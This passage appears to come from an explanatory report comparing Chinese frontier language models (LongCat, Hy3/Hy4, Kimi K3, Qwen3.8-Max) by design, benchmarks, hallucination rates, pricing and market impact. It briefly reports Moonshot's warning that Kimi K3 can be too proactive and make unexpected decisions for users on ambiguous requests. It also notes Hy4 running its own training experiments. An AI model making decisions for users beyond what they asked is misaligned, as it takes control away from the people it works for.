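- It can score whole blocks of text roughly and then score single tokens only in the best blocks. With 10,000 blocks of 100 tokens, to take an invented example, and 200 blocks selected, it would compute 30,000 scores for each new token instead of a million.

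Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, using only Chinese chips, and then on hundreds of billions more from texts up to a million tokens long. It published the weights under the MIT licence on 6 July, a week after the announcement, according to 凤凰网科技's *美团开源万亿参数大模型LongCat-2.0，同步开放国产卡推理代码* (2026) ("Meituan open-sources LongCat-2.0 and its code for Chinese chips").

### How Hy3 works

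Hy3 has a more conventional design, with 80 layers plus an extra layer that drafts tokens for speculative decoding. Users can switch its reasoning off for quick answers or set it to low or high.

A language model stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Hy3 has 64 attention heads, components that each look for different connections in the text, and they save memory by sharing eight sets of this data. From the dimensions in the model card, each token takes 80 layers × 8 sets × 2 lists × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes.

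A full window of 256,000 tokens therefore takes about 84 gigabytes. Without sharing, it would take 671 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Even with sharing, a million-token window would need 328 gigabytes for a single conversation, which may be one reason Tencent chose a smaller one.

Between the April preview and the July release, Tencent collected feedback from more than 50 products and did more post-training. It reports that in internal tests, the share of answers with made-up content fell from 12.5 to 5.4 per cent, and the rate of problems in long conversations fell from 17.4 to 7.9 per cent.

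Tencent also ran a blind test in which 270 experts judged models on tasks from their own work. Hy3 averaged 2.67 out of 4, and GLM-5.1 averaged 2.51. By then GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, had been available for nearly three weeks, so the test makes Hy3 look better than a comparison with GLM-5.2 would have.

### Repairing code and other tests

The table combines results from the two model cards with figures for Hy3 from i-SCOOP's *Hy3 by Tencent brings the open frontier within reach*. The DeepSWE scores for the American models come from Zhipu's card for GLM-5.2.

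| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Hy3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing and extending software) | 59.5 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | – | 28 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | – | 78.9 or 85.0 | 73.8 or 84.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 79.9 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | – | 92.4 | 93.6 |
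| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 90.0 | – | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| MathArena Apex (very hard competition mathematics) | – | 38.7 | – | 85.4 |

SWE-bench Pro, from the American data company Scale AI, gives a model the code of a real program and a description of a fault or a missing feature. The model has to find and change the relevant files, often several. It gets credit only if its changes make all the previously failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

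Hy3 failed to solve about 42% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 about 31%. The public version of the test has 731 tasks, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.6-point gap between LongCat-2.0 and Hy3 could easily be due to chance, and so could LongCat-2.0's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5, which 杨 cited as a sign of its programming ability.

钛媒体 concluded that Hy3 still lags somewhat in repairing complex code. The DeepSWE results are consistent with this. Opus 4.8 solved about a fifth more tasks than Hy3 on SWE-bench Pro, but twice as many on DeepSWE, where the tasks are longer.

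Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, would complete 50 steps without an error in 61 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it would do so in only 36 per cent.

Some of the gap may come from the test conditions, as with Zhipu's scores. On Terminal-Bench, Meituan's card lists a score of 78.9 for Opus 4.8, while i-SCOOP and Zhipu's card both list 85.0, so LongCat-2.0 is either 8 or 14 points behind. Meituan measured all of LongCat-2.0's scores itself but copied most of the other models' SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench scores from their developers.

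Hy3 did best on BrowseComp, where it was level with the American models and 4 points ahead of the much larger LongCat-2.0. A model with a search tool can look up facts it hasn't stored, so size probably matters less on this benchmark. Hy3 scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on MathArena Apex.

### Why a delivery company and a messaging company build models

The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the trend to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all developing language models from scratch. DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, is the closest equivalent to Meituan.

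Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors on 28 August that the company's models would support its main business by improving service for customers and merchants and its own efficiency. He said Meituan would not become a "token factory", as 秦 (2026) reported in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* ("Meituan releases LongCat-2.5").

王 expected savings in two areas. Programming assistants and agents that query databases could reduce the work of Meituan's engineers and analysts. A model with a long context window could also help dispatch couriers and handle complaints, which would lower the cost of each delivery. 王 cautioned that the model had not yet been proven in Meituan's daily operations.

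Meituan has one product for merchants, an AI workbench called Miaoshou, which runs on the LongCat models. The tea chain Guming and other brands use it to analyse sales and manage shops. In one of Meituan's examples, LongCat-2.5, the successor to LongCat-2.0, worked out a brand's profit in each sales channel, found that sales had risen 23.2 per cent while profit had fallen 1.7 per cent, and suggested how to divide resources between the channels.

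Meituan does not strictly need to train its own model for any of this. It could download GLM-5.2 for free and adapt it with its own data. But training from scratch lets Meituan fit the design to the chips it can buy and avoid depending on companies such as Alibaba, which competes with it in food delivery. It is hard to judge whether these benefits justify the cost, since Meituan has published no figures for the savings.

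Tencent has a clearer use for its own model because it has so many products to put it in. Caixin's *Tencent Launches Final Hunyuan 3 Model With Free AI-Agent Feature* (2026) reports that Tencent added Hy3 to its Yuanbao assistant on the day of the release. Yuanbao can now produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations from a request in ordinary language, at no charge. Hy3 also works in:

- WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, agents for office work and programming
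- ima, which answers questions from a user's collected documents
- Marvis, an assistant that manages files and diagnoses problems on a computer
- customer service for businesses on WeChat
- an assistant for players of the game *Path of Exile: Advent*

These products also help Tencent improve the model, since their users show where it fails. Yuanbao is free to use and Tencent pays for every token it generates, so a small active parameter count saves the company a lot of money.

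Third-party prices for the two models are roughly in line with the difference in computation. Doubleword's *Hy3* lists the model at $0.58 per million output tokens, and Tabbit gives $1.20 for LongCat-2.0 on OpenRouter. LongCat-2.0 thus costs about 2.1 times as much as Hy3, and it has 2.3 times as many active parameters. But GLM-5.2 has fewer active parameters than LongCat-2.0 and cost $4.40, so price also depends on what the seller thinks customers will pay.

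### Hy4 and LongCat-2.5

On 28 August Tencent (2026) released Hy4 preview, a much larger model than Hy3, with 770 billion parameters (49 billion active) and a context window of more than a million tokens. It has almost the same number of active parameters as LongCat-2.0 but needs only half the memory. It cost $2.50 per million output tokens.

In an internal blind test with 163 experts and 203 engineering tasks, Hy4 preview averaged 2.99 out of 4, against 2.94 for Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. The scores are close enough to put Tencent level with the two start-ups. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026) reports that the preview could be slow on complex requests and sometimes checked its own work too much.

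Tencent also used the preview in its own development. The model found bottlenecks in the software that runs it and made changes that raised throughput by 31.8 per cent. It also proposed and ran experiments on training methods, which Tencent called an early form of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps improve AI.

Meituan's LongCat-2.5 is the same size as LongCat-2.0 and adds image understanding. Meituan offered a preview from 25 September, as TechNode's *Meituan releases LongCat-2.5-Preview with image understanding* (2026) reports, and released the official version on 2 November. According to Meituan, its results mostly fall between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

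LongCat-2.5 scored 38.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol but behind Opus 5, according to 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) ("Meituan releases new 1.6-trillion-parameter model"). Meituan also cut the experts' precision from eight bits to four, halving the memory they need. This change and software tuned to Chinese chips together raised throughput by about 40 per cent, 秦 reported.

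Two days later, Tencent released the official Hy4, which can also process images and operate a computer through its screen or command line. The company promised to publish the weights within days. It recruited 213 professionals, most from other institutions, for a blind test of 579 financial tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04 out of 4, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both 2.68.

Tencent reports that Hy4 made things up in 7.2 per cent of cases, down from 12.95 per cent for the preview. Both rates are higher than the 5.4 per cent it reported for Hy3, but the tests probably differed, so the figures don't show that Hy4 is less reliable.

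## Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, and it can process images as well as text. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* notes that the largest Chinese models until then, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each had 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot charged far more for K3 than other Chinese developers did for their models, but K3 still attracted more users than Moonshot's servers could handle. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes awe among developers on launch day and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington.

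### How the experts fit

K3 has 93 layers, 92 of which use a mixture of experts. In each of those 92, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token. The model uses 104 billion parameters per token, or 3.7 per cent of its total, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

Moonshot could fit in so many experts because each one is small. A token reaches a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. K3 compresses the list to 3,584 numbers before the chosen experts work on it, then expands it again. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a technical study of how to run the model efficiently, gives dimensions that work out to about 33 million parameters per expert. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts total 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Without the compression, the same number of experts would need about 5.4 trillion.

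A router tends to favour a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained. K3's router adds a correction to each expert's score so that underused experts get picked more often. The original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes. Older methods adjust the corrections by trial and error, but Moonshot calculates them from the distribution of the scores, a method it calls Quantile Balancing.

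Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights, so the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. That is slightly less than GLM-5.2's files, which use 16 bits per parameter and take up 1.51 terabytes. Moonshot still recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips. With 64, each chip would hold 14 experts per layer. The formula used above for Hy3 implies that a server would have to process about 256 tokens at once to use 99 per cent of K3's experts, compared with about 108 for Hy3. K3 therefore needs even more traffic than Hy3 to be economical.

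### A memory that doesn't grow

In standard attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Zhipu and Meituan reduced the computation by selecting which earlier tokens to use. Moonshot replaced standard attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers with a method it calls Kimi Delta Attention.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each attention head in those layers keeps one table of 128 by 128 numbers. For each new token, the head looks up what the table already holds for similar tokens and writes in only the difference, or delta. The table stays the same size however long the text is, so computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. With 96 heads per layer, the tables hold about 109 million numbers in total, as many as Hy3 stores for 660 tokens.

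A table of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a million-token text. K3 therefore keeps a form of standard attention in the other 24 layers, which can access individual earlier tokens. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a pattern of three delta layers followed by one standard layer, and SemiAnalysis lists the final layer as standard too. The memory these 24 layers need still grows with the length of the text.

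Moonshot also changed how layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, which makes any single layer's contribution harder to distinguish. With "Attention Residuals", a layer can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones. Moonshot says this raises training efficiency by about 25 per cent with under 2 per cent overhead, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*.

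The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the model's overall efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which would mean that Moonshot needed about 40 per cent as much computation to reach a given quality. This is Moonshot's own estimate, and it includes gains from better data and training methods as well as from the new design.

### Weights and licence

Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July and published them that day, with the technical report and three of its training software tools. For the first eleven days, outsiders could use K3 only through Moonshot's service and couldn't confirm its size.

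Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, calls the licence a modified MIT licence. Moonshot AI added two conditions for large companies:

- A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

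Neither condition applies to internal use or to companies that get the model through Moonshot or its certified partners.

The first condition counts all of a group's revenue, so a cloud company such as Microsoft needs an agreement however little it earns from K3. This gives Moonshot a way to make money when other companies host K3. Zhipu gave up that option for GLM-5.2 by publishing it under the plain MIT licence. By September, Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

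### Strengths and weaknesses

K3 led Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding table, probably by a small margin. It had 1,679 points, while Fable 5 had 1,654 in June. If Fable 5's rating had barely changed since then, voters would have preferred K3's work to Fable 5's about 54 per cent of the time.

Moonshot wrote in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall. The table shows some results from the later model card.

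| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| FrontierSWE (very hard software projects) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (many hours of programming) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
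| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 | – |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | – |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

Excluding image and video tests, K3 beat Fable 5 on 13 of the 33 tests for which the card gives both scores, and Sol on 24 of 34. Moonshot's statement that K3 trailed Sol is more modest than its own results suggest. This may be partly because Moonshot chose the tests, and partly because benchmarks may not capture the "noticeable gap in user experience" it found between K3 and both American models.

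K3's lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon is doubtful. Fable 5 has safeguards that hand some requests to a weaker model, and this happened on 35 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test. K3's lead on Terminal-Bench shrank from 3.7 points in the announcement to 0.3 on the card because Moonshot replaced Fable 5's score with a higher one.

Independent results were mostly close to Moonshot's. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, 13 points more than Kimi K2.6 and third behind Fable 5 and Sol. K3 came first on a test of automating office software. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists later results of 93.5 per cent on the science test GPQA, the same as Moonshot reported, and 85 per cent on Terminal-Bench, about three points less than Moonshot reported.

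Moonshot also published demonstrations of long tasks. In one, K3 spent 48 hours designing a chip that could run a tiny language model, and the design worked in simulation. In another, it took about two hours to reproduce a known astrophysics result, work that Moonshot estimated would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. These demonstrations show what K3 can do at its best, but not how often it fails.

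Moonshot warns that K3 can be too proactive. Because its training emphasised long, hard tasks, it may make unexpected decisions for users when a request is ambiguous. It also works badly if the software around it fails to send back its earlier reasoning. In Moonshot's example, the model generates five random numbers in its reasoning and shows the user three. If the user then asks for the other two, the model can't answer correctly without that reasoning. Moonshot therefore advises against switching to K3 in the middle of another model's session.

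K3 was slow as well. Artificial Analysis measured its output at about 33 tokens a second, while the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives 62. Speed varies with server load, so both figures may be right for different days. A 4,000-token document would take about two minutes at the lower speed and one minute at the higher. At maximum effort, users also waited about 74 seconds for the answer to begin, compared with a median of 17 seconds for large open models.

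### What a 51 per cent hallucination rate means

Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for K3, up from 39 per cent for Kimi K2.6. This does not mean that half of K3's answers are false.

The rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions. Models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get fully right. The formula is i / (p + i + a), where i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined to answer.

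K3 also answered many more questions correctly than K2.6, 46 per cent against 33. Applying both rates to the 6,000 questions gives these approximate numbers:

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,980 | 2,760 |
| Wrong | 1,570 | 1,650 |
| Declined or partly correct | 2,450 | 1,590 |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |

K3 gave about 780 more correct answers than K2.6 and only about 80 more wrong ones. Excluding partly correct answers, K3 was right 63 per cent of the time when it answered, compared with 56 per cent for K2.6. The rate rose mainly because K3 declined far fewer questions.

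The higher rate is still a drawback for someone who has an obscure question and can't check the answer. When K3 can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about half the time. It does so more often when it reasons less, about 77 per cent of the time at low effort on a later version of the test. K2.6 had improved on its predecessor, K2.5, for which Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 65 per cent.

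### An expensive Chinese model

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. K2.6's output tokens cost $4 per million, so the output price is now 3.75 times as high. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and K2.6 uses about 32 billion, so most of the increase matches the extra computation.

Input often costs less than the list price. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it has recently stored, and reports that more than 90 per cent of input in coding work is billed at this rate. At exactly 90 per cent, the average input price would be $0.57 per million tokens.

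Some customers would save little by using K3. In July, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was only about 10 per cent cheaper than Sol, which ranked above it. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task and the preview of V4 Pro cost $0.04.

Chinese models are not always cheap. At July's output prices, Fable 5, the most expensive American model, cost 3.3 times as much as K3, but K3 cost 17 times as much as V4 Pro, another Chinese model. Gordon notes that Chinese companies often accept lower profits to win customers. Moonshot had less reason to, because it already had more demand than it could serve.

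Eleven providers now offer K3, and competition could push the price down. But the licence requires most large providers to make a deal with Moonshot first, which probably limits how far they can undercut it. Moonshot has since lowered its own prices. For a typical mix of input and output, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists K3 at $2.31 per million tokens and its successor, K3.1 Pro, at $1.54.

The Economist wrote that K3 offers 95 per cent of Fable 5's performance for 70 per cent less money. The saving is correct for the price of output tokens, which is $15 for K3 and $50 for Fable 5, but may not hold for a whole task. If K3 used 3.3 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, its output would cost about the same.

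The 95 per cent is plausible but depends on the tests. On the 31 text and agent tests on Moonshot's card where both models have a score out of 100, K3 averages 99 per cent of Fable 5's score. Moonshot selected those tests, so a slightly lower figure seems fair. K3's results range from 82 per cent of Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, a research physics test, to 125 per cent on a test of customer service at a bank. For a customer who needs help with research physics, the gap would be much larger than 5 per cent.

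### Full servers and falling shares

Demand for K3 soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity. The company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions and changed its consumer membership plans, as the Chinese technology outlet 全天候科技 (2026) reported in *七月起，大模型进入“无限战争”* ("From July, large models enter an 'infinite war'").

On 17 July, the day after K3's release, Zhipu's shares fell 28 per cent and MiniMax's fell 16 per cent. Goldman Sachs attributed this to great uncertainty about which Chinese AI companies could keep a lead. Zhipu's shares fell 40 per cent over two days. If those were 17 July and the next trading day, Monday 20 July, the fall on the second day was about 17 per cent. K3 may not have been the only cause by then, because Alibaba had announced a preview of Qwen3.8 on Sunday 19 July. Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares rebounded strongly on 21 July but remained well below their earlier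 highs.

K3 was unlikely to take much of Zhipu's revenue in the short term, but 全天候科技 argued that it undermined the assumption behind Zhipu's share price that the company would stay ahead. A lower share price makes Zhipu's next model more expensive to finance. Earlier in July, Zhipu had raised about HK$31.4 billion by issuing new shares equal to 4.2 per cent of the company. It would have had to issue about 7 per cent to raise the same amount at a price 40 per cent lower.

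K3 did not cause all of that month's losses. Zhipu's shares had already fallen 20 per cent on 10 July, which 全天候科技 attributed to the new shares and to early investors becoming free to sell.

American chip companies lost value too, because K3 cast doubt on whether the United States could stay ahead by spending more on computing. Gordon reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 1.6 per cent and that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, briefly losing its place as the world's most valuable company to Apple. Nvidia's loss probably built up over several days, since the index fell so little. OpenAI later responded with price cuts of its own.

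### The plan to list in Hong Kong

At the end of 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote to staff that the company was in no hurry to go public because it could raise enough money privately. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot told investors that it was preparing to list in Hong Kong in as little as six months. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million in June and that a new funding round valued the company at more than $30 billion, or 100 times that revenue.

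An investment banker close to Moonshot told 全天候科技 that Zhipu and MiniMax had at times traded at more than 500 times their sales, and that such an opportunity was unlikely to last. K3 also gave Moonshot a reason to raise money, because the company was turning customers away for lack of computing capacity.

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September. It first had to dismantle its overseas holding company to satisfy Chinese regulators, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. China Money Network reported that Moonshot aimed to raise $3 billion and that investors in a funding round then under way valued it at $50 billion. DeepSeek was worth about $74 billion and Zhipu $66 billion. As of 6 October, Moonshot was still planning the listing, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report.

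## Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and released the official version on 3 August. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and can process text, images and video. It was the first of Alibaba's top-tier "Max" models with downloadable weights. Alibaba updated it on 2 September but did not release the new version's weights. The new version took first place on Arena's front-end board.

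### Four versions under one name

Alibaba offered the preview through its own subscription services at a tenth of the usual rate, with plans starting at 35 yuan (about $5) a month, as 李 (2026) reported in *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Max预览版，编码能力仅次于Fable 5* ("Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max preview, with coding ability second only to Fable 5"). The company ranked the model just behind Claude Fable 5 but shared no benchmark results, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

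Two independent developers criticized the preview. One told 钛媒体 that it sometimes got lost in long reasoning and never reached a workable solution. The other ran their own front-end design tests and found the results clearly worse than advertised. These are two people's impressions of an unfinished model, but the September version still seems slow. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists it at 43 minutes per task, against a median of 12 for comparable models.

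| Version | Date | How to get it | Images | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 19 July | Alibaba's subscriptions | Yes | 1 million tokens |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | API | Yes | 1 million |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 12 August | Download | No | 262,144, extensible to about 1 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 2 September | API | Yes | 1 million |

Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models, published the weights the week after the official release, as Alibaba had promised. But the download is a reduced version that lacks image input and built-in tools and can't answer without reasoning first.

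The benchmark results on the downloadable version's model card are for the fuller API version, and Artificial Analysis has no Index score for the download. A bank that wants to run the model on its own machines would have to judge it largely by the API version's results. The two versions probably perform similarly on short text tasks, since the API version is based on the same model.

The name "Qwen3.8-Max" indicates the model's generation and approximate size but not its post-training, which can change while the name stays the same. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation for an earlier Max model, the plain name points to a dated version, called a snapshot. Customers who need consistent behaviour can request a snapshot by its date, but Alibaba typically maintains it for only a month after the next one appears. If the same rules apply to Qwen3.8-Max, a company that has tested its software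 against one snapshot will have to test again fairly soon.

### Size and design

The model uses 95 billion parameters per token, about 4 per cent of the total. In each of its 92 layers, a router sends each token to 10 of 512 experts, and one more expert processes every token, according to Qwen's model card.

Like K3, the model has 69 layers with a table of fixed size, so only the other 23 need more memory as the text grows. The dimensions on the card give 23 layers × 4 sets × 2 lists × 256 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 94 kilobytes per token, so a million-token conversation would take about 94 gigabytes. Tencent's Hy3 stores more than three times as much per token, although it is an eighth of the size.

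Alibaba charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for K3. Qwen3.8-Max does only about 9 per cent less computation per token than K3, which is too small a difference to explain a 60 per cent lower output price. Alibaba runs its own data centres and designs some of its own chips, which may lower its costs, and it can also afford a lower margin on each token.

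Most of the improvement over earlier Qwen models seems to come from reinforcement learning. Alibaba trained the model on practice tasks ranging from single steps to several days of work, in folders of varying complexity and with different sets of tools. The average score on a group of benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725 during this training. It peaked at around 4,000 practice environments and then dipped slightly. Alibaba hasn't disclosed its training data, and Anthropic has accused the company of illicitly obtaining outputs from Anthropic's models.

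### Claims and demonstrations

Alibaba (2026) presented the model as suited to long programming projects, office work and visual tasks. Its examples include reviewing legal documents, turning a floor plan into a 3D interior and making a searchable database from 100 hours of video.

In the longest demonstration, the model spent 16 days building a command-line tool called oh-my-cli. Without human help, it turned users' requests into a list of jobs, wrote the code, tested it and repeated the cycle. In another, it reduced an encryption circuit from 8,298 logic gates to 678 over about 500 rounds. It kept finding large improvements late in the task, when agents often stall.

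Alibaba wrote that Qwen3.8-Max "outperformed human participants" in a contest to identify what customers want by reading their messages. The model beat 458 of 526 human teams, but up to 68 teams did better.

The model also reproduced a published paper on selecting training data, then improved on the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. That gain is less than one problem. The model tried 18 ideas, so the best one could have come out slightly ahead by luck.

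Alibaba also had the model run online shops for a simulated year, using anonymised data from Alibaba's shopping sites. The model started with 100,000 yuan and had to negotiate with suppliers, 152 of whom were fraudulent, and cope with events such as typhoons. It finished with 416,252 yuan, 38 per cent more than GLM-5.2 in second place. The test is closer to a real business than most benchmarks are, but Alibaba designed it and knows online retail better than its competitors do.

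### Alibaba's own test results

| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 86.6 | 74.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 67.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 56.6 | 21.6 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| PaperBench (reproducing research) | 93.0 | 64.8 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
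| CoWorkBench (Alibaba's office-work test) | 74.8 | 64.6 | 72.3 | 75.9 | 71.5 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 82.8 | 79.1 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.6 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 53.3 | 47.2 |

These results don't support the idea that only Fable 5 is better than Qwen3.8-Max at coding. On the card's 12 coding tests, Qwen3.8-Max beat Opus 4.8 on six and lost the other six. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the ten tests for which both have scores, but four of those ten are Alibaba's own tests. On the six outside tests, each model won three.

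Across all subjects, Qwen3.8-Max beat Fable 5 on 7 of 26 tests and tied on 2. It did best at following instructions and on professional questions in law, finance and health. As with Moonshot's card, safeguards may have routed some of Fable 5's tasks to a weaker model.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.8-Max at 56 on its Intelligence Index, level with Opus 4.8, 10 points above Qwen3.7-Max and one point below K3, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. After the Index revision of 6 August, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and K3 scored 60. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the model also had the highest score on the simulated banking test, at 51.3 per cent.

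Alibaba priced Qwen3.8-Max's tokens 20 per cent lower than Qwen3.7-Max's, but the average cost of a task more than doubled, from $0.53 to $1.14. K3 cost $0.86 per task, despite its much higher token prices.

The office-work test GDPval-AA shows why, as Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task and Qwen3.7-Max took 14. The software resends the whole history at every step, so if each step adds one unit of text, 14 steps require 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 units of input and 64 steps require 2,080, about 20 times as many. The measured increase was 15-fold. The extra work raised the model's rating by 468 points, which on the standard Elo scale means that a judge would prefer its work to its predecessor's about 94 per cent of the time.

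The new model is also more likely to make things up. On AA-Omniscience, the test of obscure facts, its hallucination rate rose from 23 to 40 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 31 per cent. It guessed more often, giving roughly 1,660 wrong answers to the 6,000 questions instead of 950. K3's hallucination rate rose too, but K3 also gave hundreds more correct answers than its predecessor.

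### First and twentieth on Arena

Alibaba did more post-training on coding and office tasks for the September version, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). That version entered Arena's front-end board in first place with 1,691 points. In the same week's rankings, which 凤凰网 reproduced, the August version was twentieth on the overall board, where visitors make requests of every kind, and the September version was not yet listed there.

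The extra training explains little of the difference, because the August version was already fourth on the front-end board. The table shows its results on three boards. The last column uses the chess formula to estimate how often voters would prefer it to the leader.

| Board | August version's rank | Its score | Leader's score | Preferred to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end | 4th | 1,669 | 1,691 | 47% |
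| Overall | 20th | 1,479 | 1,508 | 46% |
| Code | 29th | 1,519 | 1,552 | 45% |

The model was almost equally close to the leader on all three boards. Its ranks differ so much because the overall and code boards are far more crowded near the top. The top ten models on the overall board were within 19 points of one another, while the top ten on the front-end board were spread over 75. A model 29 points behind the leader on the front-end board would have ranked fifth. Many models probably answer everyday questions about equally well, while differences between web pages are easier to see.

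The September version's first place is also uncertain. It led Claude Opus 5 by 4 points, with a margin of error of 19 points after only 1,390 votes. Its 22-point gain over the August version is about as large as the two versions' combined margin of error, so it is probably a real but modest improvement.

Alibaba had announced on 3 August that the model ranked fifth in Text Arena, much higher than twentieth. Early votes may have favoured it, and newer models such as GLM-5.3 ranked above it by late August. Alibaba may also have counted each company only once, but by late August that method would still have put it sixth at best, behind Anthropic, Meta, Google, Moonshot and Zhipu.

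### What a cloud business gains from a model

Moonshot and Zhipu depend on selling access to their models, but Alibaba can also rent out the computers that models run on, including to its competitors. TechNode reported in August that one of them, MiniMax, had raised the ceiling on its spending with Alibaba Cloud to $1.2 billion.

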